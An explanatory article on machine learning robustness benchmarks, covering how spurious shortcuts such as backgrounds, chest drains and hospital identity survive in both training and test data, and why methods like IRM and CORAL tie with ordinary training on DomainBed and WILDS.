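# Benchmarks built from naturally occurring data, and shortcuts that survive in both training and test sets

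## What a robustness benchmark tests, and what natural and built benchmarks are

A robustness benchmark is a set of labelled data and scoring rules that researchers use to measure how well a machine learning model performs on data from sources outside its training set. Hospitals and ecologists depend on these measurements because they run models on patients and places that the training data did not cover. A score can mislead them when the new data share an accidental clue with the training data, because the model can appear robust while getting its right answers from that clue.

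*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so the network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. Now suppose its developers had first tested it on new photographs from a country missing from the training data. If cows there also mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, the network would pass, because the background still predicts the label.

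The network is trained on the photographs in the training split and scored on those in the test split. An environment, or domain, is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera location or a year. In this example, each country is an environment. Test photographs from the training countries are in-distribution (ID), and photographs from other countries are out-of-distribution (OOD). The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the one the task is about and holds across environments. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which helps prediction in some environments and can fail in others. A model can use the background to predict the label because of that link, so the background is a shortcut. If the background still predicts the label in the test data well enough to make using it worthwhile, it is a preserved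 shortcut.

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one training environment and 90% in another. A test set from the new country might fall between them, with 500 photographs of each animal, grass behind 85% of the cows and sand behind 85% of the camels. A model that relies only on the background would classify 850 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, but it would misclassify all 75 cows on sand and all 75 camels on grass. Worst-group accuracy exposes this failure. The tester groups the test data by label and shortcut value, and reports accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Here that is 0%, against an average of 85%. But someone has to suspect the shortcut beforehand and record its value for every test picture.

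Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes average error on the pooled training data, and nothing in that objective favours shape over scenery. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small numerical model of the problem. Let the core feature X₁ have variance σ², let the label be Y = X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let the shortcut be X₂ = Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear predictor within one environment is then

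Ŷ = X₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²X₂/(σ² + 1).

With σ² at 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, the weight on the shortcut is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, and ERM on the pooled data gives a weight of about 0.94. In a new environment with σ² = 30, outside the training range, this predictor has a mean squared error of about 1, while a predictor that uses only the core feature has an error of 30. Anyone comparing the two on that test would choose the ERM predictor. But if X₂ is fixed at a million regardless of Y, the ERM predictor becomes useless, while the core-feature predictor is unaffected.

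Arjovsky and colleagues want to minimize a model's error in the worst possible environment, max R^e(f), where R^e(f) is the expected error of model f in environment e and the maximum is taken over every environment that could arise. A benchmark measures error only in the few environments available to its builders, and how close this comes to the maximum depends largely on how well the shortcut predicts the label in those environments.

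### Environments taken as found, and environments with a chosen shift

A natural benchmark uses environments as they occur, without controlling how shortcuts relate to labels. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the largest early suite of this sort. It has ten datasets, including wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps, tissue slides from five hospitals and source code from 8,421 repositories. In most of them, the test environments are absent from training, such as a different hospital. The satellite images are split by date, with models trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards.

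*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the other standard suite, which combines seven image datasets. Five of them have environments that nobody built around a shortcut. The environments are four camera-trap locations in Terra Incognita, four older photo collections in VLCS, and photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes in PACS. Office-Home and DomainNet also vary the style or source of the images. Training on photographs and testing on sketches is natural only in a loose sense, because someone chose that pairing, but nobody chose how backgrounds or colours would correlate with labels.

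The makers of a deliberately shifted benchmark change, choose or rebalance the test data so that a named shortcut weakens, disappears or reverses, as in Colored MNIST (tinted handwritten digits) and Waterbirds (birds on altered backgrounds). The cow photographer could make one by looking for cows on beaches.

Natural benchmarks answered a reasonable complaint about built ones. Koh and colleagues point out that robustness to a synthetic shift need not carry over to the shifts that occur in use, and they cite a method that helped on a standard vision dataset but consistently hurt performance on satellite images. With a natural benchmark, however, researchers don't know what changed between training and test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe the domains in their non-synthetic datasets as varying in unknown ways.

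### The tie with ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had produced dozens of algorithms meant to outperform ERM in new environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which tries to learn a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Background predicts "cow" with 80% accuracy in one country and 90% in another, so no single classifier that uses background is optimal in both, and IRM should discard it. CORAL matches the means and covariances of a network's internal features across environments. Group DRO trains on whichever environment or group currently has the highest loss.

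DomainBed compared such methods under the same conditions. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all environments but one, tested on that one, and repeated this for every environment. They tried twenty random settings of each algorithm's hyperparameters (choices, such as learning rate, that training does not set) and ran the whole study three times from scratch. The first version compared nine algorithms and required training 45,900 networks. With tuning on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% across the seven datasets. The best competitor, CORAL, reached 67.2%, and IRM reached 66.0%. The 2021 conference version covered fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, and no improvement was statistically significant.

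WILDS pointed the same way on quite different data. The table gives six of its ten datasets; higher is better throughout.

| Dataset and environments | Score | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | CORAL, OOD | IRM, OOD | Group DRO, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, camera traps | Macro F1 (all species count equally) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, hospitals | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
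| FMoW, years and world regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon, reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer (average for ID) | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150, code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments, demographic mentions | Worst-group accuracy (average for ID) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

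ERM scores much lower in the OOD column than in the ID column. Koh and colleagues chose shifts that caused such a drop and left out those that caused little or none, including several in Yelp and Amazon reviews. To check that a drop did not merely reflect harder test data, they trained a second model, where they could, on a mixture that included the test environments and checked that it did well in those environments.

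But a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a shortcut has failed. Earlier work on similar tissue data suggests the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. A model could lose 23 points because the new slides have unfamiliar colours, while some other shortcut still predicts tumours as well as before.

CivilComments is the exception in the table. The task is to flag toxic online comments, and classifiers tend to associate toxicity with the mere mention of certain demographic identities. The comments are used as found, but the scoring groups them by label and by which of eight identities they mention, then takes the worst group's result. This lowers ERM's score from 92.2% to 56.0%, and Group DRO recovers 14 of those points. The gains for CORAL and IRM are weaker evidence for those methods, because in this implementation they came from showing the model more examples of the minority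 groups.

These figures are several years old and come from networks that are small by present standards, but the pattern has largely held. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine video, sound, text or sensor signals. Specialized methods improved only marginally on ERM, and none was consistently the best. On sentiment analysis, the best method scored 66.6% and ERM scored 65.6%. The gap was larger for fault diagnosis in motors, at 78.2% against 69.9%, but one of the strongest methods on action recognition came last there. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM scored 83.8% on PACS, ahead of IRM and CORAL, while newer methods reached 87.3%. Some of the newer methods change the network's architecture as well as its training, so part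 of their lead may be unrelated to shortcuts.

### Two readings of the result

If methods designed to remove spurious correlations bring no gain on data from real hospitals and cameras, one interpretation is that there may not have been much to remove, and that shortcuts do little harm in practice. Many researchers saw further support for this view in "accuracy on the line", the tendency of models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy to also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took better ID generalization to be a dominant factor behind better OOD generalization.

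The other reading is that the tests are at fault. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the popular datasets lack the shifts in spurious correlations that would make a shortcut fail. On such data, a model that drops the shortcut gives up useful information for no benefit, so ERM should match or beat the alternatives.

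The tie alone isn't enough to choose between these readings, since methods that don't work would also produce it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that tuning may also contribute, because most of the competing algorithms have settings at which they behave like ERM, and tuning can find them. IRM has a further weakness on naturally occurring data. It succeeds only if the shortcut's strength varies across the training environments, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds its training sets to vary it for that reason. If grass had appeared behind 85% of the cows in every training country, nothing in the data would have led IRM to discard it.

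Still, some of the evidence supports the second reading. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote in 2020 that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment probably changes how the images look without changing how images map to labels. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 70.2% against 58.5% for ERM, but only when tuned on data from the test environment; with ordinary tuning both scored about 52%. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports much larger gains for a method that beats ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which gender can act as the shortcut. That method also uses unlabelled data from the test environment, which DomainBed's rules forbid, and most of its rivals did little better than ERM or worse. A method can therefore beat ERM by a wide margin when the shortcut fails in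 the test data, but not every method does.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the second reading in a paragraph on broader impact in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Some associations, such as the one between occupation and gender, are pervasive. Naturally collected benchmarks scored in broad aggregate, they write, "may preserve such correlations across both training and test environments". A model that relies on such a correlation would still perform well out of distribution, so the correlation would look benign even though it lowers accuracy on the data where it doesn't hold.

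The word "may" makes this a claim about what could be happening inside a benchmark, so each benchmark needs its own check. The claim holds for a particular dataset only if the shortcut predicts the label in the test split, the models use it, and it leads them to wrong answers in some cases. The claim also assumes that an association that holds nearly everywhere can still count as a fault, which not everyone accepts.

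The mechanism is easy to produce. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports that buses and trucks in road-scene data are mostly white in every domain. Raising the strength of this colour bias from 0.75 to 0.9 increased accuracy on trucks by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks fell by 21% on a test set without the bias.

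## How the same shortcut ends up in the training and the test data

To find out whether a benchmark has the same shortcut in its training and test data, it helps to look first at how its makers collected and split the data. Shortcuts get into the test set in several ways, and testing in a new hospital or with a new camera prevents only some of them.

### One collection, split at random

Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data they already have. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) say this is because gathering test data in the wild is expensive and slow. But a random split carries the collection's quirks into both the training and test sets. If a shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of a large collection, it will agree in 90% of a random test set of 1,000 images, give or take a percentage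 point or two. A larger test set would usually match the collection even more closely.

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of its training photographs of cartons have Chinese watermarks, usually across the middle. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, learned to recognise cartons by these watermarks. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports tests of 20 models with artificial watermarks. The models' outputs separated marked from unmarked images much better when the characters were Chinese than when they were Latin, Hindi or numeric, as one would expect if the models had learned to use watermarks from the training photographs. If a developer set aside a random tenth of the cartons for testing, both the training and test sets would contain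 watermarks, and a model that detected watermarks would be scored as if it recognised cartons.

Medical researchers often put all of one patient's images in either the training set or the test set, so that a model can't score well by recognising the patient. Both sets still share the hospital's scanners, labelling habits and treatment routines.

### The same recipe, repeated

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a test set of entirely new images, now called ImageNetV2, to find out whether almost ten years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the scores. They followed ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could, returning to the photo-sharing site Flickr, reusing the documented search queries and taking only images uploaded in a similar period. Crowd workers then looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked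 those that showed the class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues sampled ten images per class so that these frequencies matched those of the original test images.

Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly moved. The fourth-best model became the best, while ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet 64th. A straight line fits the results well:

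new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Because the slope is above 1, the better models lost slightly less accuracy. Overfitting to the old test images would have had the opposite effect. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they instead used the ten most frequently selected images in each class, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test images.

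Later work has explained much of the drop. A selection frequency from ten workers is a noisy estimate, and ImageNet's makers had already thrown out most doubtful images, while the new Flickr pool still had many. So if 75% of workers picked an image, its true selection frequency was probably lower than 75% if it came from Flickr and higher if it came from ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed every image to 40 workers and measured average frequencies of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias this noise caused, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to images with several valid labels. The raw gap is still present in *Hard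 or Mislabeled?* (2026), where 36 models average 79% on the original images and 72% on ImageNetV2.

None of these explanations involves a shortcut that stopped working, and the stable ranking can't show that the models avoid shortcuts either. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a ranking could arise. Give each model a skill s, and let the difficulty of the test images have mean μ and variance σ². Accuracy is then

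Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Harder images raise μ and lower every accuracy, but the order of the models stays the same. Nothing in the formula depends on where the skill comes from. Suppose one model looks only at the animal and is right 80% of the time, while another looks only at the background, which agrees with the label 85% of the time. The background model will come first on any new test set where those two rates hold.

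ImageNet contains many shortcuts that the recipe could reproduce. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a test set of images that show a feature that often accompanies an object, but not the object itself: bird feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars, water jets without fireboats. Classifiers named the missing object anyway. In two pictures of bees on a feeder, "hummingbird" scored higher than "bee", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The features were found by analyzing one classifier but also fooled others, which suggests that the shortcuts come from the training photographs.

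In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured more generally how much backgrounds matter. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery, and pasted each object onto either its own background or a random one. A ResNet-50 scored 65.9% on the original backgrounds and 46.6% on random ones when the object covered a quarter of the picture, and 38.6% and 8.7% when it covered a sixteenth. A pasted rectangle looks odd on any background, so the difference within each pair is more informative than the scores themselves.

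A second Flickr search for hummingbirds will probably return pictures with feeders again, since people photograph hummingbirds where they can get close to them. The crowd workers would not have removed those pictures, because their instructions were to accept an image regardless of other objects and clutter in the scene.

Test data differs more from the training data when it is collected in a different way. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve image datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Cars in Caltech-101 tended to be seen from the side, for example, while ImageNet had many racing cars. When they tested car classifiers on datasets other than the one used for training, average precision fell from 53.4 to 27.5 out of 100. But they also noted that most of these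 datasets came from the internet, where photographers share habits. For example, nearly all the mugs in a Google image search had the handle on the right.

Modern collections are just as easy to tell apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, reported that a network could identify which of three huge web collections an image came from 84.7% of the time, where chance would be 33.3%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of this to differences in the images' original resolution, which leave marks even after resizing. When they grouped the images by content, the groups matched the sources little better than chance. Grouping this way can miss fine differences, but if the result is broadly right, switching from one web collection to another changes low-level properties such as resolution more than it changes content, and a shortcut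 such as water under boats would be present in both collections.

### Associations that the world supplies

Torralba and Efros use boats to show how hard this is to avoid. Almost every photo of a boat has water in it, so a classifier can find boats by finding water. They propose adding many photos of rivers, lakes and seas without boats. More photos of boats won't help, even if they come from other countries.

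*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a real example of the cow on the beach from the thought experiment. It shows a commercial image tagger's output for three photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For one beach picture, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for the other they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are only anecdotal evidence, but they illustrate how rarely an ordinary photo collection would expose the problem, because few people photograph cows by the sea.

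Social patterns work the same way. If most nurses in most countries are women, photographs of nurses from a new country will mostly show women. CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, contains very few blond men, and models that learn to detect blond hair typically use gender as a clue. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that ordinary training reaches 92.4% average accuracy on CelebA but 50.5% in the worst group. A new set of celebrity portraits would probably have the same shortage of blond men, and average accuracy would look just as high.

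### Traces of a diagnosis already made

In medicine, treatment for the labelled condition often changes what the image shows. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and patients then have further X-rays with the tube in place. Radiologists still mention the pneumothorax in their reports on these X-rays, so the X-rays enter a dataset as positive examples.

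*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain, and 80% did. The model's overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.87, in line with the published result for this kind of model. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

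A clinician would worry most about the lower figure, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis. Yet doctors had already treated most of the pneumothoraces in the test set.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may not be entirely due to the drain, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the drained cases to have more accurate labels as well. But *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence that models were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was visible, even in patients without a pneumothorax. This happened with both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, which come from different hospitals, so a change of hospital does not necessarily remove the shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) that models exploiting common medical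 practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

### A new scanner, the same association

Chest drains also illustrate how a benchmark can seem difficult without exposing a shortcut. A model trained on images from one hospital may be less accurate on images from another because the scanners differ, even if drains predict pneumothorax equally well at both.

Hu and colleagues separate these two effects formally. Let X\* be the core features, Z the other properties of the image and Y the label. They assume that the relation between X\* and Y never changes, that the labels keep the same frequencies, and that X\* and Z are independent once the label is known. Then

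P(X\*, Z, Y) = P(X\*, Y) · P(Z) · P(Y | Z) / P(Y).

A new environment can change P(Z), how common each background or scanner Z is, or P(Y | Z), how likely each label Y is for a given background or scanner. Only a change in P(Y | Z) tests whether a model relies on a shortcut that can fail.

They then made each change separately. The task was to predict gender on CelebA and to read the digit on Colored MNIST. The non-core properties were hair colour and digit colour, respectively. The table gives average accuracy across six networks on CelebA and five on Colored MNIST.

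| Data | What changed in the test set | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colours | 97.9% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | Link between hair colour and gender | 99.1% | 28.3% |
| Colored MNIST | Digit colours | 93.9% | 37.9% |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and digit | 97.6% | 0.3% |

The networks performed best on in-distribution (ID) data when they could use a shortcut, and worst on out-of-distribution (OOD) data when that shortcut failed. On CelebA, new hair colours lowered performance far less than breaking the link between hair colour and the label. On Colored MNIST, however, unfamiliar colours alone lowered performance by 56 points, a larger drop than most natural benchmarks show. So even a very large drop doesn't prove that a shortcut has failed, and the same is true of the differently stained tissue slides in Camelyon17.

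### Natural collections in which the shortcut changed

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect pneumonia. The labels marked 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai as pneumonia, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone predicted the pneumonia labels with an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two. Technicians had placed metal markers on patients in ways that differed between hospitals, but the network didn't need them, because most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

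A model trained on data from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. The combined score was higher because many of the comparisons behind it were between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and a healthy NIH patient, where knowing the hospital is enough to tell which patient is sick. At Indiana, which was not in the training data, the model scored 0.815.

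To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

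The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model scored on patients from the same two hospitals, and it did worse at Indiana in every unbalanced case. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the last column is imprecise, but the gaps in the unbalanced rows are too large to be due to chance. A developer who had only the random split would have picked the model that scored 0.899.

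Beery and colleagues found a similar effect with wildlife cameras. Their dataset had 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest. The cameras don't move, so the same rocks and bushes appear in every picture from a location, and each location has its own mix of species. If one camera mostly photographs bobcats, a model can learn to predict bobcats from the rocks. The researchers trained a model on images taken on even-numbered days at ten of the locations. Its error rate was 19.06% on images from odd-numbered days at the same locations and 41.04% on images from nine new locations.

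The species mix was similar overall in the old and new locations, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Background explains only part of it. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, errors fell to 8.14% at the old locations and 19.56% at the new ones, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double. Lighting, camera angle and the background left in each crop may account for some of the rest. The study also kept to a single region so that the plants and animals would stay consistent, so links between a species and the region's vegetation could have survived, even though links to particular rocks did not.

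So a test set of natural data can make one shortcut fail while another still works. Indiana happened to have little pneumonia, and the new cameras happened to face different rocks. A benchmark's users can't assume that other collections will also vary in a useful way.

### What to ask of a dataset's documentation

Knowing who produced the images and why helps in finding shortcuts. A photographer centres the subject and chooses the setting, whereas a camera trap fires at whatever moves. People who write sentences for language datasets also leave habits in their wording. Torralba and Efros also ask where the negative examples came from. If a dataset's "no boat" pictures are all kitchens and streets, a model can still use water to identify the boat pictures perfectly.

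In medical data, the order of events matters most, because an image taken after the diagnosis may show the treatment. ChestX-ray14 took its labels from written reports, and some of its positive images were taken after treatment. Partly for that reason, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main test on another dataset, SIIM-ACR, in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax by hand. The outlines are better labels, but the chest drains used to treat pneumothorax can still appear in the images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) treats drains as a shortcut in SIIM-ACR and needed separate drain labels. CheXpert has no drain labels, so the study trained a drain detector for it and discarded every image that the detector couldn't classify with confidence.

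Search terms, filters and the rules that turn reports into labels deserve the same attention. Zech and colleagues' software labeled a Mount Sinai report positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. That rule may explain part of the large difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals.

The last thing to establish is what differs between the training and test data, and whether any suspected shortcut is among the differences. Knowing that the test data came from a different hospital is not enough, because that hospital may also X-ray patients after inserting a drain, or use portable scanners for its sickest patients. These practices may not be documented. Zech and colleagues' network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients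 (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers had to look through the images by hand to discover that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

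## Deciding whether a correlation that holds everywhere is a fault

Suppose an evaluator finds that chest drains are common in both the training and the test X-rays and predict a collapsed lung equally well in both. Using them isn't necessarily a mistake, because a drain is real evidence about a patient, and a doctor who saw one would also suspect a collapsed lung. Before testing for the shortcut, the evaluator has to explain why a model shouldn't rely on it. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can give such a reason when the association holds in every environment they have examined.

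### The case for using whatever predicts

To a statistician, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, but it can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated. Someone might predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night, even though changing the brightness would not change the tides. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease that need not cause it. If stable biology links both the sign and the disease to a common cause, the correlation can hold from one hospital to the next.

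Machine learning researchers usually worry about correlations that can fail in a new environment, so much of the dispute is about which environments count. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They formed 172 pairs from 36 image datasets, each with one dataset for training and another, with the same labels, for out-of-distribution (OOD) testing. They then took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on the first dataset of a pair, producing more than 31,000 networks.

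If shortcuts had often failed in the new data, we would expect networks with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy to have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on some dataset pairs. Wenzel and colleagues never saw that pattern. On some pairs, the two accuracies rose together. On others, networks with almost the same ID accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy, all the networks had low OOD accuracy, or the two accuracies were unrelated. They concluded that maximizing ID accuracy is still a good strategy, and that trade-offs between accuracy and robustness "may not be very common in non-adversarially chosen test sets".

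In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues cite this study by Wenzel and colleagues for the view that correlations that hold in aggregate are not spurious. Wenzel and colleagues made a weaker claim, and their evidence is limited. Their datasets include PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita, whose collectors did nothing to break the link between shortcuts and labels. They would have seen the same results whether a shortcut was harmless or was harmful but preserved in the test data.

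### Causal features against all features

It is hard to say which pixels in a photograph are core features. Tables of survey answers or medical records are easier to study because each column has a name, and researchers can ask whether it affects the label. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) used such tables to test the idea that models should rely on causes.

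The idea has a mathematical basis. Suppose the mechanism that produces the label Y from its causes never changes, while everything else may change by any amount. If the data include all the causes, the model that uses only them has the lowest worst-case error:

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))],

where ℓ is the loss and Q ranges over all the distributions that one could create by setting the features to arbitrary values. But this guarantee covers only the worst case. In a place that differs mildly from the training data, a model that uses every feature can have a much lower error.

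Nastl and Hardt used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and sorted each task's features by fixed rules. They sorted the 25 features of the diabetes task as follows.

| Class | Rule | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4 features) | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, sex, marital status, former smoking |
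| Arguably causal (17, including those 4) | Plausibly affects the label, even if the label may also affect it | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol |
| Anti-causal (6) | The label almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

The main comparison covered about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were at least as accurate, within the error bars, as models restricted to causal or arguably causal features, both on the training domains and on new ones. In seven tasks, the models with every feature also lost significantly less accuracy on the new domain than the causal-only models did. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on the new domain in all five tasks that had them.

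Misclassified features probably don't explain the result. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task, and none clearly beat the full set except a few in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those few all left out the skill the question tests, which almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly.

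The comparison is weaker evidence against causal models than the score of 16 out of 16 suggests, because many of the causal sets were tiny. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt counted only five of the 7,491 features as causal. In seven tasks, the causal-only models did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone, and such a model can't show whether causal relations are stable. The arguably causal sets were more competitive, but some hardly differed from the full set, such as the one for sepsis, which included 39 of the 40 features.

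A core feature also doesn't have to cause the label. Shadows on the lung are an effect of pneumonia, and a pneumonia detector should use them. A model that uses only causes excludes both symptoms and shortcuts, so its poor results don't show that shortcuts are safe.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps and compared how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains. It changed most for many of the supposedly causal features, including place of birth and race in the income prediction task, and barely changed for many of the others. On such data, a model using all the features should predict better than one using only the causal features.

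Let y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where x is the cause, r is a set of non-causal features and s is 1 in training. Assume that x and r are independent with mean zero, b·r has variance v and the noise has variance 1. If s stays at 1 in the test data, a linear model that uses both x and r has an expected squared error of 1, compared with 1 + v for a model that uses only x. If s becomes −1, the error of the full model rises to 1 + 4v, while that of the causal model stays at 1 + v, so the causal model now has the lower error. Machlanski and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulation.

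Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt its assumptions. Causal effects can vary from place to place. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. They put the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets where these methods succeed. *CAFE* (2026) offers some evidence of that kind. It reports tests on American census data, with models trained on California and tested on Texas or Ohio, or trained on 2014 and tested on 2018. In two of these three shifts, a method that used correlation to build new features from the original ones did worse on the new data than the original features alone. This shows that relying on correlations to build features can make a model worse, but it doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt, since the original features were not limited to causes.

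### Causes that nobody recorded

Extra columns may help because they stand in for a hidden confounder, a variable missing from the table that affects both the features and the label. In data on who receives food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who gets the stamps. Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden confounding explains both Nastl and Hardt's result and why ordinary training (ERM) performs well.

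In a made-up example, two households in one state have (X, Y) values of (1, 5) and (2, 6), and two in another state have (4, 2) and (5, 3). Within each state, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But the best-fitting line through all four points falls by 0.8 for each unit of X, because a hidden variable U has raised X and lowered Y in the second state. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

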